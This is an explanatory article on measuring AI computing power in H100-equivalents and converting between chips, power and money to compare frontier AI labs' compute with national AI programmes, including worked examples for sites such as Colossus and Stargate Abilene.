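# Comparing the compute budgets of frontier AI labs with national AI investment programmes, using H100-equivalents and their cost

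## The quantities being compared

Frontier AI labs, which build the most capable AI models, and the firms that house their machines describe computing power in chips, gigawatts of electricity, or H100-equivalents (H100e). An H100e figure is the number of Nvidia H100 chips whose combined peak speed would match that of a given set of chips. Governments announce AI programmes in money, often as one sum that covers several years and includes investment they expect from private companies. Comparing a lab with a country therefore requires converting chips into money or money into chips, and the result depends a good deal on the conversion method.

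Amazon owns a site in New Carlisle, Indiana, that the AI lab Anthropic uses. Epoch AI, a research nonprofit that tracks AI hardware, estimates that the site cost $35 billion and reached roughly 700,000 H100e of computing power in March 2026. A government could announce a five-year national AI programme also worth $35 billion, with $28 billion pledged by private investors and $7 billion paid by the state. If half of the state's share went to research grants and training courses, $3.5 billion would be left for computing. At New Carlisle's cost of $50,000 per H100e, that would buy 70,000 H100e, a tenth of what Amazon has for the same headline sum. The country would host far more if the private pledges also turned into data centers, but the headline sum doesn't show whether they will.

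### From the chip to the data center

An AI chip is a processor that performs huge numbers of simple calculations at once. Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI chips* (2026) lists Nvidia's Hopper and Blackwell chips, Google's TPUs and Amazon's Trainium among the main families. A single chip draws around 1,000 watts at full load, about as much as a microwave oven.

A server is the computer that holds the chips. A typical H100 server has eight of them, along with ordinary processors, memory and network cards. A cluster is a large group of servers joined by a fast network, so that thousands of chips can work on one job, such as training a model. A data center is the building that houses the servers, with its power supply and cooling, but the term can also cover several buildings. Epoch AI counts buildings as one AI data center if they share an owner or operator and are near each other,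 roughly within 10 km, whether or not a network joins them. One data center may therefore hold several clusters, and a large lab uses many data centers.

A FLOP is a single arithmetic operation, such as an addition or a multiplication, so a number of FLOP measures an amount of computation. FLOP/s, or FLOP per second, measures how fast a chip can do it. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* gives the H100's peak rate as 1,979 trillion operations per second when numbers are stored in a compact 8-bit format.

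Training a model takes a certain amount of work, and the time it needs depends on the hardware. The highest estimate for any model in Epoch's database belongs to OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, released in September 2026: about 940 septillion operations, or 9.4 × 10^26 FLOP, as Our World in Data reported in December. With 100,000 H100s at peak speed, the calculation is

time = 9.4 × 10^26 FLOP ÷ (100,000 × 1.979 × 10^15 FLOP/s) ≈ 4.75 million seconds,

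or 55 days. A single H100 would need some 15,000 years. Real chips spend part of their time waiting for data and for each other, so they fall well short of the peak. Dean (2025), in *Compute Forecast*, a set of projections written for the scenario *AI 2027*, assumed that they reach 40 percent of it, which would stretch the 55 days to 137. A smaller cluster could do the same work over a longer time, so the training total of a model does not reveal the size of the lab's hardware. H100e is a measure of speed. It describes what a lab could do per second with the chips it has.

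### Stock, capital cost, budget and commitment

Most of the confusion in these comparisons comes from four quantities that all describe the same machines. Suppose a cloud company builds a cluster of 100,000 H100s for $50,000 per chip, including everything from the chips to the building. A lab then rents the whole cluster for $2 billion a year under a five-year contract.

| Quantity | What it measures | Invented cluster |
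|---|---|---|
| Stock of chips | Computing power in place on a given day | 100,000 H100e |
| Capital cost | What the owner pays up front | $5 billion |
| Compute budget | What the user spends in one year | $2 billion |
| Compute commitment | What the user has agreed to spend over the contract | $10 billion |

The yearly budget of $2 billion, the owner's investment of $5 billion and the lab's commitment of $10 billion all describe the same cluster, but they are different kinds of sum. Dividing the $10 billion commitment by $50,000, as if it were a purchase price, gives 200,000 H100e, twice what the lab has. The same mistake with the yearly budget gives 40,000. The owner's $5 billion and the lab's $10 billion can't be added together either, because the owner uses the lab's rent to recover its investment and to cover electricity, staff and profit.

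Capital cost also includes more than the price of the chips. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales*, a database of shipments since 2022, calculates its cost totals by multiplying chip numbers by average prices. According to its documentation, these totals exclude the substantial costs of servers, clusters and buildings.

In the invented case the owner and the user are different companies, and this is common in practice. OpenAI and Anthropic own very little of the hardware they use, as Epoch AI explained in *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (September 2026). They rent the rest from the largest cloud companies, known as hyperscalers, and from smaller providers, so the capital cost appears in one company's accounts and the compute budget in another's. By Epoch AI's count, five companies (Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle) owned 71 percent of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025.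 Google owns its chips, but its lab, Google DeepMind, uses only part of them. Google had roughly 5 million H100e at the end of 2025, of which the lab used perhaps 1.6 million. The rest served cloud customers and other parts of Google's business.

Timing causes a further problem. A stock belongs to a date and a budget to a whole year. If the invented cluster opens on 1 July, the lab spends only $1 billion on it that year, yet on 31 December it has the full 100,000 H100e. Something like this may explain an oddity in the figures for 2025. An internal OpenAI memo estimated that Anthropic ended the year with 1.4 gigawatts of capacity, against OpenAI's own 1.9, but Anthropic's bill for the year was reportedly just over 40 percent of OpenAI's. In Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026), the suggested reason is that Anthropic's spending may have risen towards the end of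 the year. (The memo is also a rival's guess, which is reason enough for some caution.)

Growth this fast also makes annualized figures easy to misread. Epoch AI's *Data Insights* puts Anthropic's bill for compute and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026 at just under $10 billion, or nearly $40 billion annualized (the quarterly figure times four). Because spending is growing about fourfold a year, the annualized figure will be well above what Anthropic spends in 2026 and, if the trend holds, well below what it spends in 2027.

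Commitments are the least certain of the four, since most of the money has not been spent and most of the hardware does not exist yet. Plans for a site are uncertain for the same reason. Stargate UAE is a data center that the Emirati company G42 is building for OpenAI. In mid-2026 Epoch AI listed it with no computing power in place as of November 2025, 250,000 H100e expected in December 2026 and 2 million at the start of 2028. Each figure is a reasonable description of the site if its date is given.

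### Why the H100

Nvidia launched the H100 in late 2022, just as ChatGPT set off a rush for AI hardware. According to the quarterly figures in Epoch AI's *Global AI computing capacity is doubling every 7 months*, Nvidia sold about 57,000 H100s in the first quarter of 2023 and 422,000 in the fourth. The H100 made up about 70 percent of the computing power the dataset lists for 2023, when it covers only two chip designers, Nvidia and Google. In 2024 Nvidia sold another 2.7 million, counting the closely related H200.

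Epoch chose the H100 as its reference because it was the most widely used AI chip in those two years, and because a count of familiar chips is easier to grasp than a number of operations per second. The second reason is a good one, since the hypothetical cluster above has a peak speed of about 2 × 10^20 FLOP/s, which means little to most people, including many who work with computers.

Dean's forecast also uses H100-equivalents throughout, with a slightly different definition that takes account of the number format as well. The unit also appears in the technology press, as in the headline of The Decoder's *Global AI compute hits 15 million H100 equivalents, Epoch AI finds* (2026). According to the article, the H100 itself had by then fallen below 10 percent of Nvidia's AI revenue, while the newer B300 brought in most of it. The unit still works because it only needs a fixed value, but "100,000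 H100-equivalents" in a recent announcement rarely refers to 100,000 physical H100s, since a newer cluster reaches the same total with far fewer chips.

OpenAI has disclosed its capacity in gigawatts, which outsiders have to convert to H100e. A fair objection to H100e is that peak speed on paper leaves out much of what makes a chip useful. *Changing how we measure AI chip inference performance* (Li, 2026) also compares chips by their memory and the links between chips, as well as by FLOP/s. Inference, the running of finished models for users, depends heavily on memory and these links. Li's *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year* found that capacity for inference by AI agents grew 4.6 times, against 2.6 times for 8-bit computing power. H100e remains the better unit for comparing budgets, mainly because estimates in it exist for nearly all the large sites and labs, but it probably understates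 the newest hardware's advantage in inference.

### How much there is in the world

*Introducing the AI Chip Sales Data Explorer*, published by Epoch in January 2026, gives a worldwide total of more than 15 million H100e. By May, Epoch estimated the total at the end of 2025 at roughly 20 million. The two figures are compatible if the first covered sales only to the autumn, when they had reached about 16 million.

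The total of about 20 million H100e counts chips sold. Chips take time to install, and nobody knows the exact average delay. Epoch AI estimates that about 16 million H100e were running at the end of 2025 if the delay is one quarter, and about 12 million if it is two. The five best-equipped American labs together probably used less than half of what was running. The number of physical chips shipped by late 2025 also happened to be about 20 million, because the many chips much weaker than an H100 were offset by the many that were stronger.

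The total for late 2026 has to be extrapolated. Applying Li's growth factor of 2.6 to the 16 million H100e sold by the third quarter of 2025 gives about 42 million a year later. Dean's forecast of April 2025 had 18 million for the end of 2025 and 40 million for the end of 2026, so the total seems to be growing slightly faster than forecast. These totals are imprecise because most of the ranges in Epoch AI's sales data extend by a factor of about 1.5 in either direction, and the totals do not subtract retired chips.

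The stock is very unevenly spread. Customs records and production data suggest that 72 percent of the AI computing power sold since 2022 has ended up in the United States and about 10 percent in China, according to Epoch AI's *AI chips*. Europe 2031's *Compute Forecast*, part of a scenario about the continent's future, puts Europe's share at 5 percent, which would be about 2 million H100e of a world total of 42 million. Epoch AI estimates that the largest single site in November 2026, Colossus 2 in Memphis, owned by SpaceXAI (formerly xAI), had 1.475 million H100e. Epoch AI's *AI data centers* lists an estimate of around 100,000 H100e for Huawei's data center at Horinger in Inner Mongolia, which is about 7 percent of Colossus 2's total and equal to the world's largest site in September 2024.

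### From chips to a comparison

Comparing the cost of such a site with a government's spending takes several conversions. Analysts first convert the site's chips to H100e, inferring the chips from the power supply or satellite images if the owner has not disclosed them. They then multiply by a price per H100e to get the capital cost. To get a yearly cost, they spread the capital cost over the life of the equipment and add energy, maintenance, staff and taxes. They can check the result against what labs pay in rent. From the government's figure, they subtract private money and anything not for computing, then divide the remainder by the number of years. The two can then be compared in dollars per year or in H100e.

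Errors in the conversion to H100e and in the price per H100e multiply. If the conversion is 30 percent too high and the price 50 percent too high, the estimated cost of the site is nearly twice its true value. Errors like these could produce a finding that a lab outspends a country by a factor of two, but a factor of ten would be much harder to explain this way.

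## Converting different chips into H100-equivalents

The conversion takes one line of arithmetic. Epoch AI's *Methodology*, which documents its data center estimates, gives it as

H100e = number of chips × peak 8-bit FLOP/s per chip ÷ (1.979 × 10^15 FLOP/s).

A chip's H100-equivalent is its peak speed divided by the H100's, so a chip twice as fast counts as two H100s, regardless of its price or power use. For a site with several kinds of chip, the analyst converts each kind separately and adds the results.

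### Sparsity and number formats

Nvidia's datasheet gives the H100 a peak 8-bit speed of 3.958 × 10^15 FLOP/s, exactly twice the divisor used to calculate H100-equivalents. The datasheet figure assumes sparsity, which lets Nvidia's chips skip some multiplications if enough of a model's weights (the numbers by which the chip multiplies its inputs) are zero and the zeros follow a fixed pattern. Models rarely meet this condition. Epoch AI halves the datasheet figure because, to the best of its knowledge, most frontier training runs don't use sparsity.

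Using the same kind of speed for both chips, either ordinary ("dense") or with sparsity, matters more than which kind is used, because doubling both the chip's speed and the divisor leaves the ratio unchanged. The advertised speed of a new Nvidia chip normally includes sparsity, so dividing it by the H100's dense speed, 1.979 × 10^15, gives twice the correct number of H100-equivalents. When the maker quotes only the dense speed, dividing by the H100's speed with sparsity, 3.958 × 10^15, gives half the correct number.

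The conversion also depends on how many bits a chip uses for each number. Chips can store a number in 16 bits, 8 bits or, in the newest generations, 4 bits. Using fewer bits allows more operations per second but usually causes larger errors. Nvidia's Hopper generation, which includes the H100 and H200, can calculate with as few as 8 bits, and the later Blackwell generation, which includes the B200 and B300, with as few as 4. *Should the US Sell Hopper Chips to China?*, a December 2025 report from the think tank Institute for Progress, concluded that frontier labs more commonly used 8 bits even on Blackwell chips, and that most training probably did not yet use 4-bit arithmetic. This is a good reason to base the H100-equivalent on 8-bit performance, at least for training.

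Epoch AI also accepts either kind of 8-bit number, floating-point or integer, in its sales data. This matters for older chips such as the A100, the H100's predecessor, which has no 8-bit floating-point mode but handles 8-bit integers at twice its 16-bit speed.

### What each chip is worth

The table's speeds for the A100, H100, H200 and AMD's MI300X come from *Hardware Assumptions and Units*, an online engineering reference last checked in February 2026. The B200's speed is the 16-bit figure Dean used, 2.5 × 10^15 FLOP/s. The speeds for Amazon's Trainium2 and Huawei's Ascend chips are based on You, Somala and Edelman's *AI Chip Sales Documentation* (2025). All of these are dense speeds.

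| Chip | Peak 8-bit speed (10^15 operations per second) | H100e per chip (8-bit ratio) | 16-bit ratio to the H100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia A100 | 0.62 | 0.32 | 0.32 |
| Huawei Ascend 910B | 0.56–0.80 | 0.28–0.40 | 0.28–0.40 |
| Amazon Trainium2 | 1.3 | 0.7 | 0.7 |
| Huawei Ascend 910C | 1.5–1.6 | 0.8 | 0.8 |
| Nvidia H100 | 1.98 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| Nvidia H200 | 1.98 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| AMD MI300X | 2.6 | 1.3 | 1.3 |
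| Nvidia B200 | 5.0 | 2.5 | 2.5 |
| Nvidia B300 | 5.0 | 2.5 | 2.5 |

The chips rank the same in both formats because all of them, including the H100, do about twice as many 8-bit as 16-bit operations per second. A chip with unusually fast 8-bit circuits would rank higher in the third column than in the fourth. For the Ascend 910C, the match is partly an assumption, because You and colleagues found no published 8-bit speed and assumed it was about double the 16-bit speed. The 910B has a wide range because there are several versions of the chip, with 16-bit speeds from 280 to 400 trillion operations per second.

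Google's TPUs change too quickly for a single conversion value to be much use. Epoch AI estimates that the chip company Broadcom shipped roughly 800,000 of them in the third quarter of 2026, with a combined speed of 2 million H100e, or about 2.5 H100e per chip. The number of chips had risen by about 65 percent in a quarter while their combined computing power had doubled, so counting chips would have missed a good part of the growth. Nvidia's next generation, Rubin, is even harder to convert. In April 2025, Dean projected that it would have about six times the H100's 16-bit speed, based on the chip's likely size and manufacturing process rather than the rating of a finished product.

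Counting chips overstates compute when the chips are slower than an H100. You et al. estimate that Amazon's New Carlisle site had a million Trainium2 chips online by early January 2026. At two thirds of an H100 each, they come to around 660,000 H100e, close to Epoch AI's later estimate of roughly 700,000 for the site. Huawei's 2025 output of about 200,000 910B and 600,000 910C chips comes to 530,000 H100e.

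### A mixed cluster by hand

Colossus, the first large data center of Elon Musk's company xAI, makes a good exercise because it mixed three kinds of chip. In June 2025, according to IFP, it had 150,000 H100s, 50,000 H200s and 30,000 GB200 chips. If each GB200 chip is one B200, the calculation in units of 10^15 FLOP/s is

150,000 × 1.979 + 50,000 × 1.979 + 30,000 × 5.0 ≈ 545,800

545,800 ÷ 1.979 ≈ 276,000 H100e.

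The 30,000 newest chips were 13 percent of the total number and contributed 27 percent of the speed.

The total of 276,000 H100e for Colossus counts each GB200 as one B200. Strictly, "GB200" is Nvidia's name for a "superchip", a module that holds two B200s and an ordinary processor. Nvidia's GB200 NVL72 server, for example, contains 36 superchips and therefore 72 B200s. If xAI had 30,000 superchips, it had 60,000 B200s, and the site's total rises to 352,000 H100e. In Epoch AI's experience, industry sources that report GB200 counts usually mean single B200s, and it cross-checks each case. IFP's analysts read the Colossus figure this way, since they put the Hopper chips at over 70 percent of the site's computing power, which fits a total of 276,000 H100e (73 percent) but not 352,000 (57 percent).

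The superchip error and the sparsity error each double the H100e count for the Blackwell part of a cluster. Someone who made both would count the 30,000 chips as 303,000 H100e instead of 76,000, and the whole site as 503,000, without the result looking obviously wrong.

### What peak speed leaves out

The H200 has the same processor as the H100 but more memory, which it can also read faster. Each counts as one H100e, although customers pay more to rent an H200. *Hardware Assumptions and Units* lists 80 gigabytes of memory for the H100 and 141 for the H200. The H100 can read its memory at about 3.35 terabytes per second, and the H200 at about 4.8.

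A simplified case shows why anyone would pay for the H200's faster memory. A model with 70 billion weights of 8 bits each fills 70 gigabytes. To write one token (a word or part of a word) for one user, the chip has to read every weight once and do roughly two operations with each. An H100 takes about 0.07 milliseconds to do the operations at peak speed, but 21 milliseconds to read the weights. Its arithmetic circuits are therefore idle nearly all the time, and it can write at most 48 tokens per second. The H200 reads the weights in 15 milliseconds and can write at most 69 tokens per second.

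Operators get around the problem by serving many users at once, since a single pass through the weights can then produce a token for each of them. But each conversation needs its own memory. With the model loaded, the H100 has 10 gigabytes left for conversations and the H200 has 71. The H200 can therefore give about seven times as much memory to users of this model, although both chips have the same H100e value.

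How much of this advantage remains in practice depends on the model. Nexithon Technologies' *Inference Benchmarks Are Incomparable. Goodput Is the Fix* (2026) reproduces guidance from Amazon's cloud division that the H200 delivers about 9 percent more throughput than the H100 and costs about 17 percent more. On those figures the H200 is worse value, and a customer whose model fits comfortably in 80 gigabytes should probably rent the H100. The H200's extra memory is worth the money when the model or the conversations don't fit.

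In training, a chip processes much more text each time it reads the model's weights than it does in inference. IFP says training is typically limited by processing speed, while inference is usually limited by memory. H100e is therefore a better guide to how fast a cluster can train a model than to how many users it can serve.

Networking matters for both. A large model does not fit on one chip, so its parts must constantly exchange results, and links between chips in the same group are much faster than links between groups. Epoch AI researcher Li modelled this effect in the inference index described above. According to Nexithon Technologies, the index gives a chip in Nvidia's GB300 NVL72 system about 1.9 times the inference capacity of a chip in a B300 HGX server. Both systems use the same generation of silicon, but the NVL72 joins 72 chips in a fast group, while the HGX server joins eight.

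Software can matter just as much. The storage company WEKA and the cloud provider Nebius ran coding sessions on a single server with eight B300s for eight hours, first with only the chips' own memory and then with a shared store of flash memory for earlier parts of each conversation. The second set-up produced 3.7 times as many tokens per GPU-hour, largely because the server had less to recompute. The server counted as 20 H100e in both cases. The test probably suits WEKA's product, but the size of the effect suggests that a chip's rating is only a rough guide to its output.

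Real clusters also run well below their peak speed, as in Dean's forecast, which uses 40 percent. A comparison in H100e is still accurate if all chips fall short by the same fraction. But if a cluster of H100s achieves 40 percent of its peak and a cluster of Ascend 910Cs achieves only 25 percent, each 910C does half the work of an H100, not the 0.8 in the table. The 25 percent is invented, but Huawei's chips probably do fall further short of their peak, since IFP reports that their software is prone to malfunction, especially in large clusters. Google Cloud's *AI accelerator performance and benchmarking* similarly warns customers that a model trained on one chip may perform poorly on another until engineers adapt it.

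### H100 and Blackwell in tests

By its specifications, a B300 is worth 2.5 H100s. Nexithon Technologies reports that it is worth about 25 on Li's index when it runs AI agents' tasks in a 72-chip system. That second figure comes from a model of the hardware, so it needs checking against measurements.

The testing firm Artificial Analysis designed one such test, AgentPerf, around the way AI agents work. TechDefused's *NVIDIA GB300 NVL72 runs 20x more agents per megawatt in AgentPerf* explains that AgentPerf runs chains of model calls and tool use with long contexts, while older tests sent single requests. It uses the model DeepSeek V4 Pro and scores a system by the number of agents it can support at once. Wccftech's *NVIDIA GB300 Dominates Agentic AI Workloads With 20x Performance Leap Over Hopper* reported that the GB300 system supported 57.5 agents per chip and the H200 system 1.4, a factor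 of 41. Per megawatt of power, they supported 61,400 and 2,600 agents, a factor of 24.

Memory can explain much of these gaps, which look implausible next to a ratio of 2.5. DeepSeek V4 Pro has 1.6 trillion parameters, so even at 4 bits each it fills 800 gigabytes. In an eight-chip H200 server, the model takes up about 100 of each chip's 141 gigabytes, which leaves little memory for the agents. Spread over 72 chips, it takes up about 11 gigabytes of each. An eight-chip H100 server has 640 gigabytes in total, too little for the model, which may be why the H200 is the usual baseline in such tests.

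A second benchmark gives a smaller gap. *AgentX* (Quilici, Shan and Ibarra, 2026) presents an open-source test for the research firm SemiAnalysis that imitates long coding sessions with up to a million tokens of context. Nvidia reports that on this test, with the same DeepSeek model, the GB300 system delivered up to 15 times the H200's throughput per megawatt and cut the cost per token by up to a factor of ten. These figures are maximums, and a vendor can pick the most favourable point on the curve. Elsewhere Nvidia advertises up to 50 times Hopper's throughput per megawatt.

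Throughput depends heavily on how many users a system serves at once. Nexithon Technologies reports that, in results that the benchmarking group MLCommons published in November 2026, Nvidia's Vera Rubin NVL72 produced 48,929 tokens per second with 1,536 simultaneous requests, 61 times the 804 it produced with five. But at the higher load each user received only 32 tokens per second, compared with 161 at the lower load, and some waited over nine seconds for the first token. A ratio between two chips can vary just as much with load, so a single "inference equivalent" is hard to defend.

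Even the ranking of the chips can change from test to test. EconoTimes' *AWS Trainium3 Leads Nvidia GB300 by 4% in AgentX Benchmark* (2026) reports a test with a different model, in 4-bit format, in which Amazon's newest chip came out slightly ahead, although Nvidia's system returned the first token sooner.

IFP had been more sceptical of Blackwell. Its analysts objected to Nvidia's earlier claim of a 30-fold advantage over the H200 in inference because Nvidia had compared 4-bit models on Blackwell with 8-bit models on Hopper, chosen tasks that favour large networks, and ignored the H200's lower price. After correcting for this, they estimated near parity per dollar for many inference tasks and at most a fivefold advantage for Blackwell. The corrections are sensible, and the estimate may still hold for small models and short conversations. The AgentX results suggest that a fivefold advantage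 is too low an estimate for long agent sessions with very large models. According to Quilici and colleagues, this kind of agent work came to dominate inference traffic in 2026.

The evidence on training is more limited. IFP estimates that matching a Blackwell training cluster with H200s would cost about 50 percent more. That estimate depends heavily on peak 8-bit speed per dollar, where the H200 offers 70 percent of what the B300 does, so it isn't an independent check on H100e. Still, it suggests a much smaller gap than in inference.

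### Other definitions of the same unit

Some analysts compare chips by their 16-bit speed, which gives nearly the same answer for current hardware, as the table shows. This works better for comparisons that include chips from before the H100, when labs trained in 16 bits or more and some chips had no fast 8-bit mode.

US export rules measure chips by total processing performance (TPP), which is a chip's speed in trillions of operations per second multiplied by the number of bits in the number format. The H100's TPP is about 15,800 in both 8-bit format (1,979 × 8) and 16-bit format (989 × 16). TPP stays the same when halving the bits doubles the speed, so it is useful for comparing chips whose makers quote speeds in different formats. Dean defines one H100-equivalent as 15,800 TPP. According to IFP, the H100 and H200 exceeded the export threshold almost tenfold in December 2025.

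The B300's value in H100-equivalents depends on the number format used. The chip is three times as fast in 4-bit as in 8-bit format, so its TPP is 1.5 times higher at 4 bits. Using the 4-bit speed makes it equivalent to 3.8 H100s instead of 2.5 and places it above the B200, with which it ties in the table. The higher value is appropriate if users work in 4 bits, as they increasingly do for inference. For training, the 8-bit value is probably more accurate.

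The choice of numerical precision can greatly affect comparisons between countries. IFP estimated that if no American chips reached China, legally or otherwise, the United States would obtain 21 times as much computing power as China from chips made in 2026. That figure counts Blackwell chips at their 8-bit speed, and counting the same chips at their 4-bit speed raises it to 49 times.

TPP is the right measure for questions about export law, and it suits long price series that span several formats. Epoch AI uses it for performance per dollar, but uses the plain 8-bit definition for its data center and sales figures. The widely used 8-bit definition is the best choice for comparing the hardware of labs and governments, because it stays close to how labs train. However, it can understate the gap when one side has much newer machines. If a government had 100,000 H100s and a lab had 100,000 B300s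 in 72-chip systems, the lab would have 2.5 times as many H100e. If both used their chips to run large models for AI agents, the gap would be about 25-fold on Li's index.

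## Estimating the size of a data center from power and satellite images

When the owner of a data center does not disclose its chips, analysts estimate its size from what is visible outside, mainly the cooling equipment. Nearly all the electricity a chip uses turns into heat, and Epoch AI's *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub* (2025) notes that the chillers needed to remove it are hard to hide. Analysts count the cooling units and calculate the IT power they can support. They then infer which chips the owner probably installed, divide the IT power by the power each chip needs, and convert the resulting chip count to H100e.

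### From cooling units to megawatts

Epoch AI finds candidate sites through news reports, company announcements and satellite images. An AI data center can look much like a warehouse from above, but it usually has large fans on or around the building, rows of diesel backup generators and an electrical substation nearby. American operators normally need an air quality permit for the generators, and the application gives their number and size. Backup capacity often matches the site's peak demand, though less reliably at the largest sites.

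The cooling model uses the specifications of hundreds of products to predict how much heat a unit can remove, given its type, its floor space and the number and size of its fans. Two formulas follow:

IT power = capacity per cooling unit × number of units ÷ cooling overhead

Facility power = IT power × peak PUE

The cooling overhead accounts for heat from power supplies and lighting, which makes the cooling capacity somewhat larger than the IT power. Power usage effectiveness (PUE) normally means the energy a whole site uses over some period divided by the energy its IT equipment uses. Peak PUE uses power capacities instead of energy, and is slightly higher because cooling systems use the most power on hot days. Epoch AI assumes a peak PUE of 1.2 for hyperscalers and 1.4 for other operators unless it has better evidence about a site.

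One of Google's buildings in Omaha, Nebraska, has seven cooling towers, each with two 5.5-metre fans. The model estimates their combined capacity at 210.5 MW. A permit for the building lists a water flow of 144,480 gallons per minute, which corresponds to about 212 MW using standard industry conversions.

Agreement is not always this close. Product specifications alone would allow errors of up to a factor of two in either direction. Where Epoch AI had another estimate, the model's results were 77 to 118 percent of it. But the analysts had tuned the model partly on those same cases, so this comparison is a weaker test than it looks.

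Mistaking one kind of cooling equipment for another can cause a larger error. Epoch AI first mistook air-cooled condensers at Microsoft's Fairwater site in Wisconsin for evaporative cooling towers and estimated 1.5 GW, which was unrealistic for a building of that size. In July 2026, Epoch AI's *Microsoft Fairwater Wisconsin* gave 369 MW for the part of the site in operation.

Other researchers rank the evidence differently. *AI climate trajectories shaped by growth, power choices and decarbonization* (2026) starts from reported or validated power, then uses racks and floor space, and turns to chip counts only near the end. Epoch AI trusts a known chip count more than its own cooling model. *Assessing the Carbon Emissions and Energy Consumption of U.S. Hyperscale Data Centers* (2026) fills in missing capacities with a machine learning model whose inputs include floor area and local climate.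 That is reasonable for ordinary data centers, but AI equipment draws more and more power per unit of floor area, so floor area is probably a poor guide to the capacity of the newest sites.

### How many H100-equivalents a gigawatt supports

If the chips are known, the IT power is

IT power = number of chips × server power per chip × 1.14.

Server power per chip includes the chip's share of everything else in its server. The factor of 1.14, the IT overhead, covers network and other IT equipment outside the AI servers. For an undisclosed site, the analyst turns the formula around:

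number of chips = IT power ÷ (server power per chip × 1.14).

Estimating a data center's size from its power requires a guess at the type of chip. Epoch AI looks at which chips the owner was acquiring and assumes they take one quarter to install. For a Microsoft site that opened by the second quarter of 2025, it assumes Nvidia's B200, and for a Google site that opened in early 2026, a mix of two TPU generations. If it knows only the rated power of the bare chip, it first has to add the power used by the rest of the server. For chips not made by Nvidia, it multiplies the rated power by 1.74 to cover both the server and the IT overhead.

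An H100 needs 1,275 watts at the server, or 1,453 watts with IT overhead, so a gigawatt of IT power supports about 688,000 of them. A GB200, counted as a single B200 chip with its share of the server, needs 2,090 watts. A gigawatt supports about 478,000 of these, or 1.21 million H100e at 2.53 H100e each. The table gives the same calculation for other chips, using power figures from Epoch AI.

| Chip | IT power per chip (watts) | H100e per chip | H100e per gigawatt of IT power |
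|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia H100 | 1,453 | 1.00 | 0.69 million |
| Amazon Trainium2 | 871 | 0.66 | 0.75 million |
| Google TPUs, fleet average | varies | varies | 1.01 million |
| Nvidia GB300 | 2,216 | 2.53 | 1.14 million |
| Nvidia GB200 | 2,090 | 2.53 | 1.21 million |

The GB300 provides slightly fewer H100e per gigawatt than the older GB200 because it draws more power for the same 8-bit speed. Epoch AI's 90 percent range for the IT overhead is 1.00 to 1.35, which would put the GB200 at 1.0 to 1.4 million H100e per gigawatt.

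Newer hardware provides more H100e per gigawatt. Fairwater Wisconsin should have 4.5 million H100e on 2,263 MW, or 2.0 million per gigawatt, when Microsoft completes it in 2028. A gigawatt announced for 2028 may therefore provide nearly three times as much computing power as a gigawatt of H100s.

The estimate also depends on whether a company's power figure covers the servers alone, all IT equipment or the whole facility. SpaceX's S-1, the filing an American company makes before selling shares to the public, gives the first cluster at Colossus 2 about 110,000 GB200 chips and 210 MW of "compute power". That is 1,909 watts per chip, close to what the servers alone need, so Epoch AI's *Colossus 2* treats it as server power and lists 239 MW of IT power and 278,000 H100e. With a peak PUE of 1.4, the cluster's facility power is about 335 MW. Mistaking the 210 MW for facility power would lower the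 estimate to 182,000 H100e.

OpenAI's disclosed 1.9 GW for the end of 2025 could also be either IT power or facility power. Epoch AI gives a 90 percent chance that it is IT power and estimates 1.74 million H100e on that basis. If OpenAI meant facility power, the total would be just over 1 million.

### Stargate Abilene

Stargate Abilene is a Texas data center with eight buildings, developed by the company Crusoe. Oracle owns the chips and OpenAI uses them. Epoch AI had six sources for the facility power of each building, including direct reports and its own cooling and chip models. They ranged from 139 to 190 MW, and it settled on 147 MW as the most trustworthy value. An analyst with only that figure, the default overhead for a site like this and a guess that the chips are GB200s would calculate:

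147 MW ÷ 1.4 = 105 MW of IT power

105 MW ÷ 2,090 W ≈ 50,200 chips

50,200 × 2.53 ≈ 127,000 H100e per building.

This estimate can be checked against Crusoe's figures. According to Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate*, Crusoe disclosed 50,000 Blackwell chips per building and also reported an IT power of 103 MW. The match is close, but this is partly because the analysts chose 147 MW after comparing sources that included the chip model.

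Using 139 MW instead would give 120,000 H100e per building, and 190 MW would give 164,000. Assuming the wrong chip would change the estimate more, since the same calculation with 147 MW and H100s gives 72,000.

Power figures can also reveal an error in a chip count. heise online's *OpenAI, Oracle and Meta in the race for the largest gigawatt supercomputers* put the completed site at 400,000 GB200 boards, or 800,000 Blackwell chips, on 1.2 GW of electricity. That leaves 1,500 watts per chip for everything, including cooling, but the server alone needs 1,833 watts per chip. heise online probably mistook 400,000 single chips for two-chip modules.

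Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate Abilene* lists all eight buildings as operational from 1 November 2026, with 824 MW and 1.019 million H100e, but the last quarter of that capacity is inferred. On 10 September, Oracle told investors that it had delivered six buildings with 618 MW, which corresponds to 764,000 H100e, and gave no date for the other two. Building 8 looked in March 2026 roughly as Building 3 had looked the previous September, so Epoch AI assumed that it would also need seven more months. But Epoch AI's own log has Building 3 opening in late May, eight months after the September image, which would move Building 8 to late November. Building 8 is probably running by now, but 764,000 H100e remains the better supported figure.

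OpenAI planned to expand Abilene to 2.1 GW but dropped the plan, and Microsoft has taken the adjacent 900 MW site. Older announcements therefore overstate how much capacity OpenAI will have there.

### Errors and coverage

Epoch AI expects an IT power estimate to be within a factor of 1.4 of the true value about 80 percent of the time. For a site listed at 500 MW, that range is 357 to 700 MW. For computing power, Epoch AI uses a factor of 1.3 for sites that have held the record for size and 1.5 for the rest, because it has researched the record holders more thoroughly. It expects opening dates to be right within three months for the record holders and six months for the others.

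The cooling model can't be used at some sites, such as Amazon's New Carlisle campus in Indiana, which has no obvious external cooling. In October 2025 the head of Amazon's cloud division said that about 500,000 Trainium2 chips were running in Indiana, which is consistent with the seven buildings that Epoch AI's *Anthropic-Amazon New Carlisle* counted as operational. To estimate when later buildings will start operating, Epoch AI mostly relies on how long earlier ones took to do so after their roofs were finished.

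Infrared drone video of Meta's Prometheus site in Ohio in August 2026 showed hot roof vents on four of six tent-like buildings, and about 69 percent of the adjacent gas plant's turbine capacity in operation. Epoch AI's *Meta Prometheus* counts four buildings as running on this basis. Such video is much better evidence that a building is running than a finished roof, but it is available for few sites.

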